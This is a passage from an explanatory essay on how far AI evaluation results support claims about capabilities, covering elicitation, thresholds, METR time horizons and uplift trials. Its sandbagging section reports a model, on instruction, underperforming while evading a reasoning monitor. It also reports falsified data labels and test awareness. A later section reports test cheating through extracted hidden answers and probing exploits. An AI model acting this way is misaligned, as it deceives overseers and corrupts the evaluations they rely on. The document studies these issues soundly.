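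These percentages correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals or evasive replies and 6 wrong answers. Without the 16 refusals and evasive replies, the score is 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold. Counting every refusal as a success is more cautious, because nobody knows how many of those questions Astra could have answered. A more direct method is to test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained not to refuse. OpenAI does this for some of its other biology tests.

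Time limits can also hide an ability. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used browser. Astra worked with up to 64 subagents, and human experts supervised but gave no ideas. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the build it broke into turned out to lack some of the released version's protections. It needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. Evaluators with a one-day limit would have recorded a failure.

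Irregular, a security company, tested Astra without public internet access and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its targets may have been harder than OpenAI's, but a reader who saw only Irregular's result could easily have underestimated the model.

### What would make an inability claim credible

Evaluators have to elicit a model's abilities at least as well as the people the claim is about would. To find out whether model A can serve tenants through a fixed advice line, they can test it with that line's prompt and tools. If the claim is that no member of the public could get dangerous help from a model, they have to match the efforts of users who will spend weeks on it and share what works.

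OpenAI acknowledges that its results for Astra are a "lower bound" on the model's capabilities, because further prompting, more training or longer runs might bring out more. The results support the claim that Astra is at least this capable. Test results alone cannot show that a model is unable to do something, because that would require an upper bound.

Evaluators can come closer to an upper bound on a model's ability by showing that extra effort no longer raises its score. This is convincing only if they have varied the tools, the memory, the number of attempts and the training as well as the reasoning effort. With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose by 16 points between medium and high reasoning effort, by 4.5 points at the next step and by 3.4 at the last. Someone who varied only reasoning effort might have concluded that Astra was approaching its limit in the low sixties, but changing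 how the harness handled memory raised its score to 98.6%.

The result also has to be far enough below the level that would cause concern to allow for both chance and elicitation methods that nobody tried. By Wilson's method, zero successes in 30 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to 11% per attempt. At that rate, someone who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

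One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether its models have doubled the pace of its AI research and development. Anthropic concluded that its latest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached this threshold, but the margin was very thin. The blogger thezvi, who reviews each new system card, reports that the model's card estimates the pace of progress at 1.88 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When Anthropic refitted the estimate 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. In response to Anthropic's conclusion, thezvi objects that these numbers can't rule out a doubling.

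METR's own investigation, summarised in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reached a similar figure of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The objection is strong, but it overlooks that both estimates measure how fast a capability index is rising, while the threshold concerns how much of the speed-up comes from using AI. METR attributes most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI. If AI accounted for 60% of the extra progress, a total of 1.88 would imply a speed-up from AI of roughly 1.5, but the top of METR's interval would imply one slightly above 2. Anthropic's conclusion may have been right, but the estimates left no margin for error.

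A claim that a model can't do something should also be treated as temporary, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games tripled without any change to Sol. Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. Any claim about what Astra can't do in a short session would need to be checked again for an agent that runs all day.

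New models make old conclusions obsolete even faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to thezvi, Anthropic disclosed one day after releasing Mythos 5.2 that it had met its research threshold. It based this judgment on what it expected from future models rather than on current ones, so the disclosure did not contradict the system card. Even so, a reader who relied on the card for the company's overall position had outdated information within a day.

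### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose, for example because a low score on a test of dangerous skills would lead to fewer restrictions. Researchers call this sandbagging. Giving the model a better prompt or more time might not reveal what it can do, because it would be deliberately holding back.

OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, to test whether it could do so without being caught. Astra's accuracy on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, a drop that could easily take a model from above a threshold to below it. OpenAI then had a monitor read the model's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When Astra had instructions to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately failed, compared with nearly all of them for Sol. The monitor caught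 none of Astra's deliberate failures on a software test.

Telling Astra that its reasoning was monitored, without asking it to hide anything, did not make its sandbagging harder to catch on the multiple-choice questions. The first layer of OpenAI's ordinary monitoring system did badly on those questions whatever the instructions, catching almost no sandbagging by either model. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

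These experiments show that Astra can underperform on purpose when OpenAI asks it to, but they provide very little evidence of how often it does so unasked. The nearest evidence in the system card comes from two outside testers, though neither of their results measures how often Astra deliberately fails capability tests. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, ran a simulated research task in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute found no unprompted sabotage of AI safety research.

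Apollo also warned against reading much into the low rate it found, because it had only three days and Astra's reasoning often identified the situation as a test. Test awareness is also a concern beyond OpenAI's models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 stated that it might be in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did.

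A low detected rate would not show that sandbagging is rare either. If a model sandbagged on 5% of questions and the monitor caught 11% of those cases, evaluators would see it on about one question in 200. The current evidence therefore gives no reason to think sandbagging is common, but it can't rule that out.

Evaluators can check for deliberate underperformance without relying on the model's reasoning. They can compare its score on a dangerous subject with its score on harmless questions that experts find equally hard. They can also train it briefly on a few similar tasks. If its score then rises much more than those examples could account for, the model probably already had the ability. A clever enough model might evade both checks, but it would have to underperform consistently across many subjects and keep doing so through the training.

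### Which result would have changed the conclusion?

One complaint about AI companies' 2025 reports was that they gave test results and a reassuring conclusion without explaining how one led to the other. OpenAI said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its model o3 matched or beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth, but OpenAI did not say what score would have meant the model could provide such help. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them to human performance. Anthropic listed thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant. It also stressed that Claude Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 lacked dangerous capabilities.

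Without a stated threshold, a company can accept any result as reassuring, just as it could with a non-inferiority margin that it chose afterwards.

OpenAI has improved considerably on biology. The Astra card gives a numerical threshold for each test, on two levels. "High" means that a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. "Critical" means that it could help experts create new threats, or carry out the whole process without human involvement. The table leaves out two tests that OpenAI is retiring.

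| Test | Level | Threshold | Astra | Adjusted for refusals, or helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab protocols | High | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical lab knowledge | High | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | High | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Packaging of a viral shell | Critical | 0.600 | 0.528 | – |
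| Effects of protein mutations | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Coronavirus entry into cells | Critical | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of bacterial viruses (lower is better) | Critical | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

OpenAI treats Astra as High because three of the first four results exceed their thresholds, and as below Critical because none of the last four do. Outsiders can now see how far each result is from its threshold, but they still can't tell what OpenAI would have decided if one of the four Critical results had exceeded its threshold. The company calls these thresholds preliminary. It based those for the last three tests, which are new, partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and published them together with the results.

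For AI self-improvement, the card reports that Astra solved 78.05% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research. OpenAI says this is below its threshold for High but doesn't give the threshold in the text, so a reader can't tell whether Astra missed it by one bug or by eight.

The evidence on Mythos 5.2 is also mixed. The research threshold is a factor of two, which outsiders can argue about, as thezvi did. On biology and cybersecurity, thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the next biology threshold was probably not crossed, but asks what results would have changed the company's mind. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's review of an earlier Anthropic model, complained that the autonomy tests had become too easy to distinguish between models and that the company was relying on impressions instead.

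Relying on judgement has some merit because tests go out of date quickly. OpenAI is already considering dropping two of the four tests in its High group because models do too well on them. A rigid threshold on an outdated test could be worse than an expert's opinion. But experts can still write down in advance which observations would change their minds, even if no single score would.

Outside reviewers with access to private data can test such judgements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, says that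 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers.

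## What does a study of AI agents on long tasks support?

A law firm that wants help drafting leases cares about claim 5, that a model can do a kind of real work. Drafting a lease takes hours and requires finding information, noticing mistakes and fixing them, whereas an exam question has a short answer that a scorer can look up. To test this ability, researchers give an AI agent a whole task, let it work alone with tools, and judge the result.

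The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. It also found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

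### From passes and failures to hours

METR starts by choosing tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can check. The original suite had 170 tasks, and the January 2026 version has 228.

METR then finds out how long the tasks take people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that two people finish in one hour and four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

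The agent gets six runs at each task, and each run passes or fails. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns the length of a task into a probability of success:

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the model has a 50% chance of success. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two changes the exponent as much as going from four hours to eight.

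On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. These two points are enough to recover the whole curve. The longer time is 3.42 doublings of the shorter one, and the probability reaches 80% when β(log₂ h − log₂ t) is 1.39, so β is 1.39/3.42, or about 0.41. The curve then gives these values:

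| Human time for the task | Predicted success of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data, finds that human time predicts difficulty for AI well overall, but the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 falls just inside that range, which is a reason to trust that estimate less than the smooth curve suggests.

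### What 4 hours 49 minutes does not mean

The figure measures how hard the tasks are for people. It does not mean that Opus 4.5 can work unaided for nearly five hours, a misreading that Thomas Kwa corrected in a note for METR (2026). Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up.

The model also isn't dependable at that length, because it fails half the time. It fails one attempt in five even on 27-minute tasks. If the firm needed 99% reliability, the curve above would limit the model to tasks of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

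The 99% horizon also depends on the choice of curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, considers a simpler model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, as measured in human time. For Opus 4.5, the success rate would then halve with each additional 4 hours 49 minutes of task length, and the 99% horizon would be about four minutes instead of seven seconds. The simpler model fits Opus 4.5 badly, because it gives an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, while METR measured 27. Both models give the same 50% horizon, so that figure alone can't show which fits better.

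A success rate of 50% could mean that the model always completes half of the tasks and always fails the other half, or that it has an even chance on each one. METR's data fall in between. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that could tell in advance which tasks the model always completes could rely on it for those much more than a 50% success rate would justify.

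Repeated runs are informative on ordinary office work too. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a test involving emails, calendars, receipts and phishing messages in which researchers ran every task three times. GPT-6 Astra did best but passed all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. About a tenth of the attempts that produced the correct result broke at least one safety requirement.

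The human times come from people who were new to the project, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelance contractor. METR says its times are probably too long for professionals who already know the work. Suppose a solicitor at the firm drafts its standard lease in 40 minutes, but an equally skilled outsider would first need four hours to learn the firm's templates and preferences. On METR's scale, drafting the lease is closer to a four-hour task. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of economically valuable work, so a horizon for software can't simply be applied to leases.

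In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin concludes that the measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Witkin stresses differences that METR acknowledged between its tasks and real work. A program scores every task, the agent has nobody to negotiate or compete with, and few tasks involve scarce resources or have severe consequences for a mistake. These are good reasons not to convert hours on the chart into jobs. They are weaker evidence against the trend, because METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, although the horizons there started from different levels.

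### Few long tasks, and a great deal of cheating

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model passes and longer ones that it fails. The original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range the best models had reached in 2025. (The Decoder gives 14 as the size of the whole test.) The suite METR (2026) introduced in January has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only five.

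Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration after the model's release could therefore be a statistical artefact. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

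Curve fitting adds smaller errors. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026), much less than the uncertainty about Opus 4.6. The mistake had affected older models less, so it had also made progress look somewhat faster than it was.

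How METR treats cheating made a much bigger difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same harness, and it calculated the horizon in three ways:

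| Treatment of cheating attempts | Sol's 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The standard rule suits someone who wants to know how often Sol delivers the work as instructed. It may understate Sol's ability, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not been able to cheat. Counting the cheating attempts as successes mixes skill at the task with skill at breaking the test. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

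METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The figures also depend on how many cheats METR catches. AI models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them, but a cheat that nobody notices still counts as a success. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can change how often a model cheats, so a different harness might have produced a different horizon even if METR had caught every cheat.

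METR updated its chart on 20 November 2026, alongside the report by Kinniment and colleagues. The new suite adds more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of about one human work week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The longer tasks should help METR find where strong models begin to fail. But relying on estimated human times makes the horizon less certain, and a bootstrap that only resamples the tasks would not include that uncertainty.

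### Work that passes the tests but nobody would accept

In most of these results, success means that a program accepted the output, but the law firm needs a solicitor to accept the lease. METR says that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than under automatic scoring.

In a 2025 study, METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to merge into the shared code. The agent often solved the main problem but neglected documentation, formatting or tests for the new code. METR estimated that the passing solutions would need another 20 to 30 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would take for the whole task. The passing solutions were therefore unfinished, but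 they might be useful as drafts. Finding out whether such drafts save people time would take an experiment with people.

A 2026 study by METR used SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed AI-written fixes that had already passed the benchmark's tests. They would have rejected roughly half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after a review, as a human contributor normally would. The study therefore doesn't show that they were incapable of writing acceptable fixes. It does show that a pass rate on SWE-bench Verified overstates how often a project could use those agents' first attempts. (A review of passing fixes can't correct for the benchmark's opposite fault, hidden tests that reject good work.)

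Research is harder to score than code. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and co-authors took research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. This is good evidence that competent engineering isn't enough for acceptable research, but weak evidence about how often agents fail, because by Wilson's method zero acceptances out of two is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to 66%. The original authors may also be stricter than other readers because they had already decided how to answer the question themselves.

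METR's November update gives similar evidence. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

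Another METR measure, the expenditure horizon, avoids a strict division into passes and failures. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. METR measured it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a community contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% of extra speed, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. It then let six models each spend up to $10,000 per run. The gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%. The estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, so above $3,300 a person was the better investment. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very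 original. Ideas are unusually easy to check in a timed contest, so that share may be lower in other research.

### One document or a whole project

Even when people judge the work, the result depends on how much of the job the agent has to do. Two well-known studies published about a month apart in autumn 2025 gave very different impressions of similar models.

Each task in OpenAI's GDPval requires a model to produce a single deliverable, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet, from one of 44 occupations. Experts in the occupation compare it with a human professional's version without knowing which is which. At launch, they rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. The tasks took professionals about seven hours on average.

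The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as a finished commission. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

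| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | One deliverable | A whole freelance project |
| Question for the judges | Is it at least as good as the professional's version? | Would a reasonable client accept it? |
| Best result at launch | Just under 50% | 2.5% |

Both scores are now out of date as measures of the leading models, but the gap between them is still instructive. Someone could have cited GDPval alone to claim that AI nearly matched professionals, or the Remote Labor Index alone to claim that it could do almost none of their work. The two claims are compatible if each is limited to the unit of work that the study measured. Project size can't explain the whole gap, though, because the studies also cover different occupations and file types. An agent that writes a good brief might still be unable to produce a usable animation of any length.

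Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis criticized GDPval for putting every detail the model needs into the prompt, while people at work spend much of their effort finding out what is relevant. SemiAnalysis built its own test, GDPx, around finding relevant information. One task requires an agent to search about 2,000 files on a company takeover. The best model scored 12% overall in November 2026, and nearly every model scored zero on finance and law. SemiAnalysis also notes that GDPval's experts agreed with one another on only 71% of a subset of the comparisons, so some of GDPval's wins and losses depend on who judged them.

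A company can avoid some of these problems by testing models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports such a test at Epoch AI. It covered six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general capability, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. This is better evidence for Epoch AI than a general index, but other employers have different tasks and standards.

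### Why records from real work look so different

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at tasks their researchers actually give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely with the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code to serve models to users.

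Much of the apparent conflict between these rates and a horizon of a work week could come from the units. If a model had a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the same slope as Opus 4.5, METR's formula would predict 82% success on a three-hour task. But the two sources probably measure hours differently. METR counts the hours a newcomer would need, and OpenAI's researchers know their own systems well. If a newcomer would need ten times as long, a three-hour task at OpenAI would be a 30-hour task on METR's scale, and the predicted success rate would fall to 54%. The factor of ten is the upper end of an estimate cited by Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and the slope for newer models may differ.

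Naam, a technology writer, argues that the conflict is too large for that explanation. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. Projections from METR's data are 41 and 33 times as long. The gap is less extreme when expressed as success rates. If success falls with task length as gradually as it does for Opus 4.5, a 33-fold difference in length corresponds to succeeding 34% of the time instead of 80% on the same tasks. That shortfall is still large, but messy instructions or stricter standards could well account for part of it. Naam also compares the companies' records with projections from a general capability index, so some of the error may lie in the projections rather than in METR's measurements.

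### Wording the claim

The result for Opus 4.5 supports roughly the claim that, in METR's harness, the model passes automatic checks on about half of its attempts at self-contained software, machine learning and security tasks that take a skilled newcomer around five hours. The claim should also include the uncertainty, because the 95% interval extends beyond 20 hours, which METR attributes to limited data at that end. Saying that the model "does the work" would require evidence that people accept the output that passes the checks. Extending the claim to office work would also require tests on office work.

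The law firm could run its own small study of leases. It draws 60 past client files at random, gives model A the papers that a junior lawyer received at the time, and asks a solicitor to review the drafts. To find out how strict the solicitor is, the firm mixes in leases by its junior staff without saying who wrote which. Suppose the solicitor accepts 41 of A's 60 drafts (68%) without changes, with a Wilson interval from 56% to 79%. The firm can then claim that, with these papers and tools, A drafts a lease that this solicitor would accept unchanged for between 56% and 79% of files like those it has handled.

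## What does a trial with people support?

The firm's test on 60 client files shows how often a solicitor accepts a lease that model A drafted alone, but not whether the firm's junior lawyers would do better with A than they do now. They may already draft good leases from templates, or they may spend the time that A saves on checking its work. Claim 6 is that people who use the model achieve more, or do more harm, than people who don't. Testing it requires an uplift trial, an experiment that compares people who have AI help with people who don't.

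### Why the firm should draw lots

Suppose the firm offers A to all its juniors and later compares those who used it with those who didn't. The users need five hours for a lease and the non-users need six. A may have saved the users an hour, but the quicker lawyers may also have been keener to try it, and they might have needed only five hours without it.

Let Y₁ be the time a lawyer needs with A, and Y₀ the time the same lawyer would need without it. The gap between users and non-users is then

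gap = effect + selection bias

effect = average of Y₁ − Y₀ among the users

selection bias = average Y₀ among the users − average Y₀ among the non-users

The firm never observes Y₀ for a lawyer who used A, so it can't separate the effect from the bias. If it assigns A at random, the two groups have the same Y₀ on average and the bias disappears. A single random assignment may still put most of the quick lawyers in one group, but the confidence interval allows for such chance differences. Testing A alone provides no data on Y₀, however many leases A drafts.

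The effect also depends on what the other group is allowed to use. A might save twenty minutes if that group has templates and a legal search engine, but two hours if it starts from a blank page.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined in a real laboratory whether models give novices the kind of help that AI companies try to anticipate with biology tests. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together modeled producing a virus.

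Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, had access to the internet and to the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had access to the internet with language models blocked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from, but the participants unavoidably knew which group they were in.

The researchers had registered the main outcome in advance: completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models managed it (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is −1.4 percentage points. Its standard error is

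√(0.052 × 0.948/77 + 0.066 × 0.934/76) = 3.8 points

so the 95% interval runs from about −9 to +6 points. With only nine successes in all, an interval built from Wilson's method is safer, and it runs from −10 to +7.

The trial is compatible with both no effect and a moderate one, so it would go too far to conclude that language models don't help novices. It does count against some of the larger gains that people expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and a survey of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Those gains of 22 and 15 percentage points are well outside the interval for the difference in success rates. But both predictions also imply that models slightly more than double the success rate, which is within the published interval for the ratio (0.24 to 2.62). The trial is therefore better evidence about the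 difference in success rates than about their ratio.

The novices found the work much harder than expected, so the trial had too few successes to compare. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. To support a claim that the models give no meaningful help, a trial would need a margin fixed in advance, as in the test of A-lite, and far more participants.

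The other results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 64 people in each group with good attendance, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The comparison of everyone is safer because people were randomly assigned before their attendance was known, and they may drop out for reasons connected with the help they got. The groups lost almost equal numbers, 13 and 12, so the distortion from excluding them is probably small. But the researchers also compared the groups on other tasks and didn't find a significant difference on any of them.

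They then pooled all five tasks in an unplanned statistical analysis. They estimated that people with language models are 1.42 times as likely to succeed on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit is about 86%. This supports a guess that the models helped somewhat, and it makes a gain of more than 2.6-fold on an average task unlikely for people and models like these.

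Participants with models also did better at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. This is weaker evidence than the same result on 22 separate tests would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. A few strong participants can therefore raise the figures for many steps at once.

The models available included o3, which had done well on OpenAI's biology tests. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not notice when a model is wrong or know what to ask next. Both groups said YouTube was more helpful than any single language model.

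### Developers who felt faster and were slower

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a METR study, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomised tasks instead of people. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task, with equal probability.

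Every developer therefore worked both ways, so the differences between quick and slow developers largely cancelled out, much as differences between easy and hard questions do in a paired comparison. The law firm could likewise have each junior do some leases with A and some without. The drawback is carry-over, because a junior who has seen A's wording in one lease can reuse it in the next, which is supposed to be done without A.

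The developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Here are the results, converted into minutes for a task that takes an hour without AI:

| | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by the developers | 46 minutes |
| Developers' impression afterwards | 48 minutes |
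| Measured | 71 minutes (95% interval 61 to 83) |

The developers' forecasts for tasks with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times, so they were not bad judges of time in general. But they did each task only once, so to judge how much time AI had saved, they had to imagine how long the task would have taken without it. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which people can easily mistake for working faster.

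The developers also reported the measured times themselves. Judging how long they had worked on a task is much easier than judging how long it would have taken under the other condition, and alternative measures of the outcome gave a similar slowdown.

The result applies to developers who knew their code extremely well and worked on projects with strict standards and, on average, over a million lines. The researchers found signs that the developers' familiarity and the projects' size both contributed to the slowdown. They say AI might still speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code.

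*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three field experiments in which companies gave a random subset of their developers an assistant that suggests code completions. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more. This seems to contradict METR's result, but both can be right because the participants, tools and outcome all differ. Becker and colleagues prefer to measure time on tasks fixed beforehand because people with AI may split the same work into more tasks, which raises the number completed without increasing output.

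### The tasks that developers held back

METR started a larger experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports results from more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before. For these ten, allowing AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

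Neither result is statistically significant, and METR considers the data an unreliable signal because so many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some developers refused to join, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of an hour each. AI cuts the time by 5% on 70 of them and by 50% on the other 30, so the average saving is 18.5%. If the developer submits only the 70 to the trial, the measured saving will be 5%. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair among the tasks in the trial, but it can't correct for the tasks left out.

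Some developers also failed to finish tasks that they had been randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. This is worse because it distorts the comparison itself. If people abandon long tasks when they can't use AI, the tasks they complete without it are the short ones, and AI looks less useful than it is. Other developers ran several AI agents at once while working on something else, so they could no longer say how long any one task had taken.

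METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis, puts METR's overall estimate at a 6% speed-up. Its estimate rises to 20% under assumptions that deliberately favour large gains on the missing tasks and developers. The 20% figure is meant as an illustration of what selection could do, not as a best guess.

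METR believes AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier, and the results from the returning developers give some support for this. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the change from +19% to −18% is about 2.3 standard errors, which chance does not easily explain. Holding back the tasks best suited to AI would have made the improvement look smaller. But better models, more practice and a different mix of tasks could all have contributed, and the ten developers who came back may not be typical of the original sixteen.

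### Studies without a random draw

Companies have records on far more people than any trial does, including those who would refuse to work without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a software company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) over 28 months. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling output with AI in twelve months.

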